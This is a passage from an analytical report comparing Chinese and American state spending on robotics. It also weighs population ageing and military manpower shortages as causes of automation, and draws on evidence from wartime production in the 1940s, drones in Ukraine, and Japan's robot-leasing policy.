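The claim that China will spend $400 billion on robotics in 2026 probably overstates the amount by a factor of ten or more. It seems to come from a misreading of testimony that Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations gave to a House subcommittee in March 2026, printed in *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing Testimony* (2026). Doshi estimated China's support for all its industries at about 2% of GDP, or roughly $400 billion a year, and said robotics and AI were priorities within that total.

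Doshi's source was *Red Ink*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In it, DiPippo, Mazzocco and colleagues added up China's direct subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and state investment funds. The total was at least 1.73% of GDP in 2019, or $248 billion at market exchange rates and $407 billion after adjusting for China's lower prices. In a newer study, Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao estimate that Chinese industrial policy cost 4.4% of GDP in 2023. Their estimate is quoted in the Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *China's Self-Sabotaging Industrial Policy and Lessons for America*. So $400 billion may be too low for industry as a whole.

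The figure of $400 billion in state spending is not credible for robotics. Chinese buyers spent about $47 billion on robots of all kinds in 2024, according to *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026). At the 23% annual growth it cites, the market would reach about $71 billion in 2026, and the state would be spending more than five times that amount. The $400 billion would also come to more than $1.1 million for each of the 354,000 industrial robots that Chinese factories installed in 2025.

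A better figure comes from Reuters, which found that Chinese authorities had allocated more than $20 billion to robotics in late 2024 and early 2025, though even that includes loans and venture capital as well as grants. ITIF's *More Than 99 Percent of Listed Firms in China Receive Direct Subsidies* (2025) reports that 5,260 listed Chinese firms across all sectors received €35.3 billion in direct subsidies in 2022. Robot makers are unlikely to have received more than half that amount in cash.

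Some state support for automation isn't counted as spending on robotics. Doshi told the subcommittee that state banks had increased their industrial lending by $1.9 trillion over four years, partly to build factories, which then bought robots. Borrowers must repay these loans, so the subsidy is only the discount on the interest. If the banks charged one percentage point less than a commercial lender, the discount would be worth $19 billion a year, about as much as the total Reuters counted.

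### Yearly figures side by side

The table gives the main sums as yearly amounts, converted at 7 yuan to the dollar. The lower figure for private investment in Chinese robotics in 2026 assumes that the second half of the year brought in half as much as the first, and the upper figure assumes that it brought in the same amount.

| | Period | $ billion a year | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
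| Chinese state support, all industries | 2019 | 248 | Includes tax breaks and cheap credit |
| Chinese state support, robotics | 2024–25 | about 20 | Allocated, and partly loans |
| China's guidance fund, all sectors | first ten years | up to 14 | A target, mostly other investors' money |
| US defense spending on AI | 2025 | about 9 | A rough share of the budget |
| US CHIPS Act final awards | 2022–26 | about 8 | Chip plants, not robots |
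| US Army shell production | 2022–25 | about 1.2 | Shells as well as machines |
| Private investment, Chinese embodied AI firms | 2026 | 10–13 | May include state funds |
| Private investment, Western humanoid and robot-model firms | 2025 | 6.1 | Excludes ordinary robot makers |
| Robot purchases in China | 2024 | 47 | Includes purchases by state firms |
| Capital spending, four US technology firms | 2026 | up to 740 | Mostly data centers |

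The American defense figure comes from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. He told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that AI takes up about 1% of the defense budget of some $900 billion. He therefore doubts that the United States and China are in an arms race over spending, and thinks they are competing to adopt the technology better. The Western investment figure comes from the investor F-Prime (2026), which put the previous year's total at $2.0 billion.

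The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. For example, state-owned China Mobile owns a stake in the humanoid maker Unitree and has also bought its robots. With that caveat, Chinese state support for robotics looks large compared with private investment in robotics startups but modest compared with customer spending on robots.

### What the technology firms are buying

CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* projected that five American companies would spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026, compared with $326 billion in today's money for the whole Apollo program over 13 years. The companies have since raised their plans. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for the year, according to figures reported by Fortune.

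Most of this spending buys chips, servers, and the buildings and power equipment they need. A data center can start earning money as soon as its chips are running, because customers already pay for AI services over the internet. A robot earns money only in a workplace that somebody has prepared for it, and most humanoids still lose money for their buyers. Some of the spending goes to machines that move things, especially in Amazon's warehouses.

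Computing could still do more for physical automation than robot subsidies do. If Cotra is right that software limits humanoids more than their bodies do, progress depends on training better models, which takes chips. Extra computing will help much less if Lee is right that hands and motors wear out too soon.

Chinese technology firms spend far less than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, as Chan told Congress. State money therefore makes up a larger share of the total in China.

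The comparison with Apollo also shows that the effect of state spending depends on more than its size. Private investors had little reason to pay for a Moon landing in the 1960s, so nearly all of Apollo's spending added to what would have been spent anyway. If a government added $20 billion to what technology firms are already spending on data centers, it would barely change the total and might only raise the price of chips.

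### Where a small sum could matter

State money is most likely to pay for things private money would not when a product is too new to have customers. Chinese government purchases of humanoids and related systems rose from 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024, according to the Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap*. That is only about $30 million, but it would pay for 430 to 710 robots at the average price of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan given by MERICS. At the same prices, China Mobile's $17 million order in 2025 would have paid for 240 to 400 robots, or 2 to 3% of that year's Chinese output.

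Early orders also give makers the workplace experience that humanoids need to improve. Private investors could pay for some of this. Covering the losses on 10,000 humanoids would take a few billion yuan, less than a tenth of what the industry raised in six months, and investors are already absorbing some losses in the price war. But Beijing, unlike a startup, can order a state-owned power company to let unreliable robots into its workplaces.

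Firms also tend to underfund data collection, because rivals can benefit from whatever they share. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, speaking at the same hearing as Doshi, estimated that the US government directly invests roughly $100 million a year in AI data and China's invests $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Both sums are tiny compared with the cost of data centers. The estimates are Scale AI's own, and the company sells training data and would gain from more public spending on it. They also cover all AI data, not just data on physical tasks. Still, the difference is large enough to matter if a shortage of data on physical tasks is what holds robots back.

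American support of this kind was still only a proposal in April 2026. A trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles had asked Congress for tax credits, loan guarantees and advance market commitments, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Congress May Be Building a New Incentive Framework for Domestic Robotics Manufacturing* (2026). An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes a good enough one. It would supply the missing first orders, and the government would pay nothing if nobody succeeded. A tax credit for every robot produced would also pay makers for robots they would have sold anyway.

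Subsidies are a much worse bargain for ordinary industrial robots, which firms already buy in large numbers. Guangzhou began paying 20% of the price of locally made robots in 2014. If China's government did the same for the whole $47 billion market and buyers ordered 20% more, it would pay $11.3 billion a year for $9.4 billion of additional robots, because most of the money would go to firms that had already planned to buy.

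Subsidies can't quickly replace suppliers either. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States. A subsidy can cover that difference for an American maker, but only while it lasts. Grant-Chapman and colleagues think commercial factors like these have arguably mattered more to China's rise in robotics than government policy.

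## Ageing populations and shrinking armies as a separate cause

Several of the countries most threatened by rivals are also running short of workers. South Korea has more robots per factory worker than any other country. It also has a nuclear-armed enemy on its border and one of the world's lowest birth rates, and either could explain why it has so many robots. The two causes are similarly hard to separate in China, Japan and Taiwan. If a shortage of workers would have led factories in these countries to automate anyway, rivalry explains less of their automation.

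### How a shortage of workers leads to robots

Ageing leads to automation mainly by raising wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, assume that people aged 21 to 55 do the manual work in factories, which takes strength and dexterity, while older people do office and service work. When there are fewer younger people for each older one, factories compete for them and manual wages rise. In the economists' model, a firm gives a task to a machine when

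*W* / *A* > *P*

Whether a machine is cheaper than a manual worker depends on the worker's wage, how much the worker gets done compared with the machine, and the cost of renting the machine. Population ageing raises manual wages, so machines become the cheaper choice in more industries. It also makes new kinds of machine more profitable to invent, and other countries can then import them.

Rising wages in an ageing workforce should lead firms to buy ordinary robots long before they buy humanoids. On Guotai Securities' assumptions, Chinese wages would have to almost double before a 300,000-yuan humanoid paid for itself. Many industrial robots already pay for themselves or come close, so a much smaller wage rise could be enough for firms to buy them.

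### How much ageing explains

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the idea on 60 countries between 1993 and 2014, using this equation:

yearly increase in robots per 1,000 industrial workers = *b* × ageing + controls

"Demographics and Automation", by Acemoglu and Restrepo, measures ageing as the change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. The measure includes forecasts because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm buying one has to think ahead. The controls include income, population, schooling and region.

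"Demographics and Automation" estimates *b*, the effect of ageing on robot adoption, at 0.73, with a standard error of 0.22. The ratio of older to younger adults rises by 0.51 in Germany and by 0.28 in the United States. A difference of about 0.2 adds 0.15 robots per 1,000 workers each year, or three over the whole period, which is half the gap in robot adoption between the two countries. Across all 60 countries, ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption.

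Automation could itself change a country's age structure, for example if young people leave when factory jobs disappear. The economists therefore predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1985, which later robot purchases can't have influenced, and found a slightly larger effect of ageing on robot adoption. They also found that ageing countries imported more automatic welding machines and computer-controlled machine tools, but not more computers or hand-operated tools. A general taste for technology would have raised imports of all of these.

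Much of the 65% that ageing leaves unexplained is associated with income, region and the size of a country's manufacturing sector. None of the main controls measures military threat, so the 65% can't be treated as a measure of rivalry. Relations between the great powers were also fairly calm in this period, so the results can't show how much an intense rivalry would add.

Later studies mostly support the link. *Aging Economies and AI Adoption* (Nguyen, 2026) used a language model to read descriptions of new production methods from 89,380 firms in 144 countries. Only 1.9% of the firms had adopted AI, automation or robotics. An extra ten old people for every 100 of working age raised a firm's chance of adopting by 0.6 percentage points, or nearly a third. The effect was concentrated in manufacturing and in large firms. The estimates for advanced economies, which include most of the heavy users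 of robots, were too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) uses the Second World War to separate the effect of a shortage of young workers from that of a smaller population. Most soldiers killed were young men, while civilian deaths were spread across all ages. In 31 countries, each 1% of the population lost as soldiers was associated with about 9.5% higher GDP per person in 1985. Each 1% lost as civilians was associated with slightly lower GDP, possibly by chance. The economists think the scarcity of young workers pushed firms towards labor-saving machines. The sample is small, and the countries that lost most soldiers differed in many other ways after the war, so this is weaker evidence than the robot figures.

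### China's disappearing reserve of workers

China fits the pattern less well. Ge, Zhang and Zhou (2023), in *Aging in a Dual Economy*, compared Chinese cities from 2000 to 2015 and found no evidence that those ageing faster automated more. Younger workers from the countryside filled the gaps instead. When a city's ageing was one standard deviation higher, about 25% more workers aged 21 to 55 moved there, and the farms they left bought more machinery. The economists had robot figures only by industry, so they estimated each city's share from its mix of jobs. Most of China's robot boom also came after 2015, when their study period ended.

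That reserve of workers is now ageing too. China had 301 million migrant workers in 2025, only 0.5% more than the year before, according to Caixin's *China's Rural Migrant Workers Age as Shift to Services Weighs on Pay* (2026). Their average age was 43.3, and 32% were over 50. Today's average migrant will be 56 in about 13 years. Ageing therefore probably had little effect on how many robots Chinese factories installed before 2015, but it should have more from now on.

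Chinese firms also seem to have bought many robots without direct government help. In a survey described on a London School of Economics blog, 15% of the firms using robots had received a subsidy for that purpose. The rest may still have benefited from cheap loans or lower prices. The researchers thought the government supported robots both because of labor shortages and because it wanted to lead a new industrial revolution.

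Official explanations don't settle whether ageing is China's main motive for automating. Chinese state media present elder-care robots as an answer to ageing, but the Council on Foreign Relations concluded from the policy documents that the government mainly wanted growth and manufacturing strength. McCarthy's *China has another solution to its shrinking population* describes robots as a possible fix now that cash handouts and tax breaks have failed to raise the birth rate, but Xi Jinping was pushing factories to automate years earlier.

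### Who will run short next

By 2050, people aged 65 and over will make up 30–40% of the population in China, Japan and South Korea, according to UN projections cited by Acemoglu and colleagues. Workers aged 45 and over will make up about 60% of the labor force. The economists also say the population will fall by 20–30%. That is plausible for people of working age, but the UN expects China's total population to fall by only about a tenth. *China's demographic dividend has moved from age-based labor supply to skill-based productivity* (Gu et al., 2026) reports that the decline has already started, with China losing 3.39 million people in 2025.

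Taiwan's government projected in 2024 that the island's population would shrink from 23.4 million to about 15 million by 2070 and its working-age population would fall by more than half. The United States is ageing more slowly. The share of its population aged 65 and over will rise from about 17% in 2022 to 23% in 2050, according to *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026).

From demography alone, we would therefore expect China to automate faster than the United States, even if the two governments were friends. Xinhua reported that the IFR expects Chinese robot installations to grow by an average of 5–10% a year through 2029. That is at most half the 2025 growth rate, so the federation isn't relying on rivalry to cause a surge.

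### Why armies can't hire their way out

An army that is short of soldiers has fewer options than a firm that is short of workers, which can raise wages, move abroad or make less. Suppose an army pays 100,000 soldiers $40,000 a year each and would have to offer $44,000 to attract 10,000 more. It would have to pay everyone the higher rate, so the recruits would add $840 million a year to the wage bill, or $84,000 each. A machine that does a soldier's job would then be worth about twice a soldier's pay. Conscription avoids this cost, but only as long as there are enough people to conscript.

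South Korea conscripts men for about 18 months. The table's defense ministry figures come from *Conscript Pool Falls from 330,000 to 120,000* (Song, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24. The last column shows the most conscripts the country could have at one time if every man served for 18 months.

| | Men aged 20 available for service | Most conscripts at one time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 332,000 | 498,000 |
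| 2022 | 257,000 | 386,000 |
| 2035 (projected) | 228,000 | 342,000 |
| 2043 (projected) | 120,000 | 180,000 |

South Korea's forces have up to about 300,000 enlisted soldiers today, nearly all of them conscripts. By 2043 the country could not maintain that number even if it conscripted every man of service age, and in practice some fail the medical exam or do other kinds of service.

South Korea's defense ministry plans to cut enlisted soldiers from 60% of the active force to 37% by 2040, and to rely more on career soldiers, reservists and civilians. It also wants machines to take over some of the work. Defense minister Ahn Gyu-back hopes to cut the number of troops guarding the border with North Korea from 22,000 to about 6,000 by around 2040. AI would watch for intruders and mobile units would respond. The ministry aims to have about 30 times as many drones by 2040 as it has now, but it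 hasn't published the current or planned number.

Countries short of soldiers can widen conscription as well as automate. South Korea conscripts only men, and including women would roughly double the pool. Drones also need pilots, mechanics and data specialists, which offsets some of the soldiers they replace.

### Separating the shortage from the threat in South Korea

The timing of South Korea's plans helps separate the two causes. The number of 20-year-old men falls by only 11% between 2022 and 2035, then by almost half in the following eight years. The planned cut in border guards fits that timetable, but the drone purchases come much earlier. The military wants 110,000 drones by 2029 and has justified them by the need to counter North Korea, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to train 500,000 'drone warriors' to counter North Korea* (2026). It also wants a long-range attack drone in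 service before 2030. A shortage that becomes severe only after 2035 can't explain these early dates. The threat from North Korea probably does, along with the example of drones in Ukraine.

The numbers are less impressive than they look, because many of the drones are for training. *Korea launches joint drone headquarters* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the ministry plans to teach all 500,000 service members to fly them. This year it budgeted 33 billion won for the scheme and planned to hand out 11,265 commercial drones, at most 2.9 million won (about $2,000) each. The plans include just over 20,000 cheap expendable drones for combat.

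In November the ministry replaced its drone command with a smaller agency that develops and buys drones, and left the flying to the individual services. It is also working on a certification system to speed up purchases of drones that companies have already developed (Bahk 2026, *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement*).

In Japan, the effects of the recruit shortage and the military threat are harder to separate. The Self-Defense Forces, which rely on volunteers, hired about 10,000 people in the year to March 2024, roughly half their target. Japan's 2026 defense budget includes about 100 billion yen (some $640 million) for SHIELD, a coastal defense system of flying, floating and underwater drones. Either concern about China or the lack of recruits would be reason enough to buy the drones.

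The United States comes closer to showing the effect of a threat alone. Its army missed its 2022 recruiting target by 15,000 but met its 2025 target of 61,000 four months early. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced a $1 billion program to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones by the end of 2027. Since recruitment had already recovered, a shortage of soldiers probably doesn't explain the rush.

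### Factories with and without a threat

There is much less evidence that military threats speed up automation in civilian factories. Between 1993 and 2014, Germany had no pressing military rival and the United States had the world's largest defense budget. Yet in 2014 Germany had 17.1 robots per 1,000 industrial workers and the United States had 8.4. Ageing would explain a gap in that direction, but security fears would lead us to expect the opposite. Taiwan and Singapore are more alike, since both are rich, ageing and strong in electronics, but only Taiwan lives under threat of invasion. When ITIF compared the number of robots with the number expected from wages, Taiwan was only slightly further above its expected number than Singapore. A difference that small could have many explanations.

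South Korea is the best candidate for an effect beyond that of ageing. In 2014 it had 11.3 more robots per 1,000 industrial workers than the United States. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate, ageing could explain that whole gap only if South Korea's ratio of older to younger adults had risen by about 1.0, twice as much as Germany's. The ratio rose faster there than in any other country in their sample, but by much less than that. South Korea's large car and electronics industries probably explain much of the remainder.

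The military threat may also speed up automation a little, indirectly. Conscription keeps up to 300,000 young men, about 1% of the country's labor force, out of civilian work. These are the workers factories find hardest to replace, so conscription slightly worsens the labor shortage and makes robots slightly more attractive.

Israel has a young population, high wages and frequent wars, and has never been among the leading users of industrial robots. Its government has paid for drones and missile defense instead. Israel is only one country, and it has almost no car industry, but its example suggests that a government can respond to a serious threat by automating its weapons and not its factories.

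Governments also subsidise robots where no rival is involved. Japanese prefectures have helped nursing homes buy robots that lift and monitor residents, because there were too few people to do the work. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) used regional differences in these subsidies to measure the robots' effect. Homes that adopted the robots found it easier to keep staff and employed more care workers and nurses.

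## What war production in the 1940s and in Ukraine shows

The United States was not at war when it ordered its new shell plants, and a country that is fighting should be under more pressure to automate. The United States greatly increased its weapons output during the Second World War, as Ukraine and Russia have since 2022, though not only with machines.

### Three ways to raise output

Suppose a factory with 100 workers makes ten planes a month and needs to make 20. It can hire another 100 people for a second shift. Its workers can get faster with practice, which economists call learning by doing. Or it can give each worker more equipment, which is capital deepening. Only capital deepening can be automation, but not all of it is. A bigger assembly hall, for example, counts as capital but doesn't replace any workers.

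Economists separate the three with an equation for growth rates:

output growth = 0.7 × growth in hours + 0.3 × growth in capital + growth in total factor productivity

The weights are roughly the shares of income that go to workers and to the owners of capital. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth that remains after counting the extra hours and capital. It includes learning, better organization, and any errors in measuring the other terms.

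### Workers and machines in the American build-up

American factories made 6,086 aircraft in 1940 and 96,318 in 1944, a rate of one every five and a half minutes (Field 2018, *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*). In May 1940 President Roosevelt had asked for 50,000 aircraft over the whole war, and leading economists thought the country couldn't build even that many.

Much of the increase in war production came from hiring. Almost 15% of American workers were unemployed in 1940. *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2024) reports that the aircraft industry's workforce grew fourteenfold during the mobilization. Aircraft production grew sixteenfold between 1940 and 1944, so the number of aircraft per worker rose only a little, though the planes of 1944 were much larger.

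Many of the new workers were women. The share of women in the labor force rose by half during the war, but Field says most of that increase soon disappeared. Some earlier studies linked women's wartime jobs to more work afterwards. But newer research cited by Garin and Rothbaum finds that war production drew women into work without raising their later employment, because most lost their factory jobs when the war ended.

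The government also bought large amounts of machinery. American firms had made about 7,000 machine tools a year during the Depression. They made 185,000 in 1941, and by August 1942 they were making them at a rate of 365,000 a year. The government spent $15.9 billion on industrial plant, including $7 billion on new factories that it owned and private firms ran. Firms would pay to expand where they expected customers after the war, but they refused to finance big plants in the remote places that the military preferred for security. Most of the $7 billion therefore paid for factories that private firms would not have built.

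But the war also took machinery away from other industries. The government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and carmakers sent half-finished vehicles and many specialized tools to be melted down. Housing starts fell by almost four-fifths between 1941 and 1944. Railroads, shops and factories outside the war effort got little new equipment. Counting only the war plants would overstate how much machinery the war added.

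### How machinery was mistaken for learning

Economists have often used Liberty ships as an example of learning by doing. Eighteen American shipyards built 2,710 of these simple cargo ships between 1941 and 1945, all to much the same design, and needed fewer hours for each ship as they gained experience. A learning curve describes this pattern:

hours for ship number *N* = hours for the first ship × *N*^(−*b*)

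If *b* is 0.32, the hours fall by a fifth each time the number of ships doubles.

Anything else that grows with the number of ships will look like learning. Suppose a yard doubles its cranes and welding machines per worker while it builds its first hundred ships. With a capital weight of 0.3, the machines alone would raise output per worker by 23%. A researcher who assumed the equipment stayed the same would attribute the whole gain to experience.

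Peter Thompson went back to the shipyards' records and found that earlier researchers had made this kind of mistake. In an early draft of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, he found that gains in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, were strongly associated with more capital per worker. They were also associated with falling quality, which he measured by the risk that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger the crew. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) summarizes the version published in 2001 as showing that the increase in capital per worker explained a large part of the yards' productivity growth.

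Workers can learn to produce more without new machines. At the Horndal iron works in Sweden, output per worker rose 2% a year for fifteen years, or about a third in total, with no new investment. But the Liberty ships support the claim that rivalry drives mechanization more strongly than the textbook account suggests, because yards that had to build one design as fast as possible for several years gave their workers more equipment.

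### Aircraft plants short of capacity

A second problem with learning curves is that the military sent more orders to the plants it expected to perform well. Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, shows that the aircraft lines with the most experience had already been more productive a year earlier, so their higher productivity may have led to their greater experience.

To get around this, he used monthly reports from 61 aircraft plants making 83 models, which recorded the hours of work spent on the last plane delivered each month. He predicted demand for each line from the output of all other lines making the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers or fighters. When the war in the Pacific required more bombers, orders rose at efficient and inefficient bomber plants alike, so any productivity gain that followed was probably a result of the orders.

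A 1% rise in demand raised a production line's productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. Output per hour rose 60% more at plants already running close to their limits than at other plants, and total factor productivity rose twice as much. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity".

The plants managed it mostly by reorganizing:

- Before the war, workers had built aircraft almost by hand, to each customer's specifications. By 1945 nearly half the plants had adopted mass-production methods, with interchangeable parts moving through a fixed sequence of steps. Greater output went with new methods only at plants that had been short of capacity.
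- Plants sent more work to outside workshops, often in small towns that still had people to hire. The share of hours worked outside the main plant rose from 10% to 30%.
- Pay rises needed government approval, so managers tried other ways to keep workers, including childcare, buses and prize draws for perfect attendance.

Moving to an assembly line requires new equipment and splits the work into simple steps that a machine might later do, but it isn't automation. Hours worked and factory floor space both grew to about 2.5 times their January 1942 level, while aircraft output grew to 3.5 times. Floor space per hour worked therefore stayed about the same, so by this measure the aircraft industry had no capital deepening.

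Floor space is a crude measure, since it leaves out the machines. Ilzetzki also accounted for each plant's spending on equipment and got nearly the same result. But his method compares plants with one another, so it can't rule out that better machinery helped all of them.

### Whether the war made manufacturing more productive

Alexander Field, an economist at Santa Clara University, argues that American manufacturing as a whole became less productive. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field 2025) compares 1941 with 1948 because the economy was close to full employment and mostly on a peacetime footing in both years. The table combines his estimates from two papers. The figure for capital growth before 1941 is calculated from his other numbers.

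| Growth in US manufacturing, % a year | 1929–41 | 1941–48 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.43 | 1.98 |
| Hours worked | 1.22 | 1.94 |
| Capital, including government-owned plants | about 1.8 | 6.75 |
| Output per hour | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| Total factor productivity | 3.05 | −1.40 |

By 1948 US manufacturers had about 40% more capital for each hour worked than in 1941, but they produced almost exactly the same amount per hour. According to Field's *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), productivity fell faster during the war itself, by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944. He blames the sudden switch to unfamiliar products, along with shortages, hoarding and stop-start production.

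Field and Ilzetzki can both be right because they measure different things. Field imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers. It gets steadily better at building the B-24, then stops and retools to build the B-29, which cost about three times as much. Costs fall throughout each production run, yet the country may end up no better at making bombers than when it started. Ilzetzki's method measures the improvement during each run, while Field's also includes the cost of changing over.

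Ilzetzki's figures also leave out work done after a plane left the factory. To keep the lines moving, manufacturers built standard aircraft and flew them to 19 modification centers, where other workers ripped out equipment and installed replacements. Freezing a design therefore moved some of the hours it saved on the line to these centers.

Field's finding that TFP fell is less certain than his finding that output per hour hardly changed, because only TFP depends on how he values the government's plants. He values them at what they cost to build, minus retirements, although many were poorly suited to peacetime work. If he counts only private capital, TFP falls by 0.55% a year.

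Robert Gordon, an economic historian at Northwestern University, disagrees. He puts TFP growth across the economy at about 3.4% a year in the 1940s and credits the war with a lasting gain, because people don't forget what they have learned. Field replies that Gordon starts in 1940, when many workers and factories were still idle, and so counts part of the recovery from the Depression as progress. Starting in 1941 gives at most 2.6% a year, and most of that growth came from industries outside manufacturing, such as retailing, railroads and utilities, that had been short of new equipment.

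### What lasted after 1945

Much of what manufacturers learned during the war applied only to products they soon stopped making. Ships, aircraft and other transport equipment apart from cars rose from 2.2% of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7% in 1944, then fell to 2.7% in 1948. American plants built 18,482 B-24 bombers during the war, but only 742 of the later B-52s. Most machine tools on the wartime lines could do only one job, and manufacturers scrapped the majority of them when they returned to civilian work.

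The new plants had longer-lasting effects. Garin and Rothbaum compared 90 counties where the government had built large plants with about 1,400 others of similar population, excluding the country's main manufacturing centers. The military had chosen the sites for security and speed, so the two groups were similar before the war. Afterwards, the counties with plants had more factory jobs at higher pay for most of the century, and families there earned 5–10% more over the next 40 years. Men who had grown up in these counties before the war earned about 2.5% more as adults.

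These plants helped because they employed many semi-skilled people at good wages. Garin and Rothbaum warn that a highly automated plant might not do the same today. They also can't tell whether the gains added to national output or moved it from one county to another. Buyers paid about 40% of the construction cost for the large plants sold by early 1947, which suggests that they were useful but worth less than the government had spent.

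Some evidence suggests a longer-lasting effect on technology. Among aircraft plants that had been short of capacity, those that produced 10% more during the war had about 1.3% faster growth in patents over the next decade, compared with plants under less pressure. But the detailed production reports ended with the war, so Ilzetzki can't check whether the productivity gains lasted.

### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

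Ukraine has expanded drone production faster than the United States expanded aircraft production, though a small drone is a far simpler product. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that the country was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In 2026 the defense ministry's procurement agency has ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) describes the increase in deliveries as a 370% rise in production in its headline, but it is a rise of about 270% in deliveries to a single agency.

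None of these figures is evidence of automated lines, since people still assemble most small drones by hand, often in small workshops that are hard for Russia to find and bomb. Ukraine can manage this because assembly needs relatively few workers. If assembling and testing a small drone takes three hours, making 10 million a year takes 30 million hours, or about 17,000 full-time workers. Doubling output would take another 17,000. That is a small number even for a country at war, so shortages of money, parts or pilots are more likely to limit production than a shortage of assemblers. This rough calculation leaves out the work of making motors, batteries and electronics, much of which happens in Chinese factories.

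Larger drones take more work and more equipment. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Some production has moved abroad, and Militarnyi's *German Auterion and Ukrainian Airlogix Begin Production of 5,000+ Drones for Ukraine* (2026) reports on a joint plant in Germany. Like the outside workshops that American aircraft makers used, the plant adds workers and floor space that the main producer doesn't have.

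Russia has had a severe shortage of workers. Unemployment was only about 2.5% in 2024, and the army competes with factories for men. Even so, Russia has met much of its need for labor by recruiting more widely. Its big attack-drone plant at Yelabuga, for example, has hired students from a nearby technical college and young women from African countries. Russian arms makers have also bought computer-controlled machine tools from China.

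### When urgency favors workers and when it favors machines

A machine is worth buying if it saves enough labor to cover its price before the product changes. Suppose a drone workshop could buy a $200,000 machine that saves one hour of work on each drone, and an hour of labor costs $5. The machine pays for itself after 40,000 drones of the same design, which takes eight months at 5,000 drones a month. If the enemy learns to jam the drone after three months and the machine can't be used on the new version, the workshop loses $125,000.

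The answer changes if the workshop can't find more workers at any wage. Each drone takes three hours of work, so every hour saved makes a third of another drone. If the army values a finished drone at $150 more than its parts cost, that hour is worth $50 instead of $5. The machine then pays for itself after 4,000 drones, in less than a month, and is worth buying even if the design soon changes.

New capacity also has to be ready in time. In the American aircraft industry, Ilzetzki found that plants began using new floor space about nine months after paying for it. A government that expects a war to end within a year has little reason to wait for a new factory when it can add a shift at existing plants. The United States could at first draw on millions of unemployed people, and it added shifts early in the war while the new plants were going up.

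Urgency therefore leads producers to add workers when the need is immediate, designs keep changing and people are available, which describes small drones in Ukraine fairly well. It leads them to add machines when the need will last for years, the design is fixed and workers are scarce. Liberty ships met the first two of these conditions from the start and the third from about 1942. A labor shortage alone may not lead to automation, because a government can recruit workers from new places, as Russia has.

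A long peacetime rivalry gives governments time to install machines, and ageing populations in China, Japan and South Korea make workers scarce. But governments don't know which weapons the next war will need. American single-purpose tools were ideal for wartime production and nearly worthless afterwards, and the Army's trouble adapting a line at Mesquite from one shell to another shows that the problem remains. Reprogrammable robots could help if switching them to a new product costs much less than replacing a line. Governments would then have a stronger reason to automate before a war than they had in 1940.

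## How state automation drives performed in Japan, the Soviet Union and China

Governments were trying to speed up factory automation long before the present rivalry. Japan promoted robots from the 1970s, the Soviet Union included them in its five-year plans, and China made them a national priority in 2015. Each drive can be judged by whether factories used the machines and became more productive, and whether firms would have bought them anyway.

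### Japan's help for willing buyers

Kawasaki built Japan's first domestically made industrial robot in 1969, under license from the American company Unimation. It cost 12 million yen, or about 33 years of a new university graduate's starting pay, which Kawasaki Robotics puts at about 30,000 yen a month. Industries with severe labor shortages were still interested because the robot, unlike the machines on their lines, could change tasks. The robot boom came around 1980, when carmakers were putting robots on their production lines. Kawasaki Robotics' *Kawasaki Robot Story* (2018) links the boom to companies streamlining after the oil crises.

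In 1980, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) encouraged robot makers and insurance companies to set up the Japan Robot Leasing Company (JAROL). JAROL bought robots, partly with cheap public loans, and leased them mainly to small and medium-sized firms. A workshop could then pay for a robot out of the wages it saved, instead of paying the full price up front. Japan had already done this for computers through a company founded in 1961, which rented out the machines of seven makers using money from a public loan program, banks and life insurers, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Establishment of Japan Electronic Computer Company(JECC)* (2020).

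JAROL opened as the boom was starting, so it can't have caused the boom. Its early leases were also a very small share of Japanese robot sales.

Japan also let firms write off part of a robot's price early, but the saving was too small to persuade many firms to buy one. Suppose a firm buys a 10-million-yen robot, deducts an extra eighth of the price in the first year and pays tax at 50%. It pays 625,000 yen less tax that year, but the same amount more later. At 8% interest, delaying the tax for three years is worth about 130,000 yen, or 1.3% of the price.

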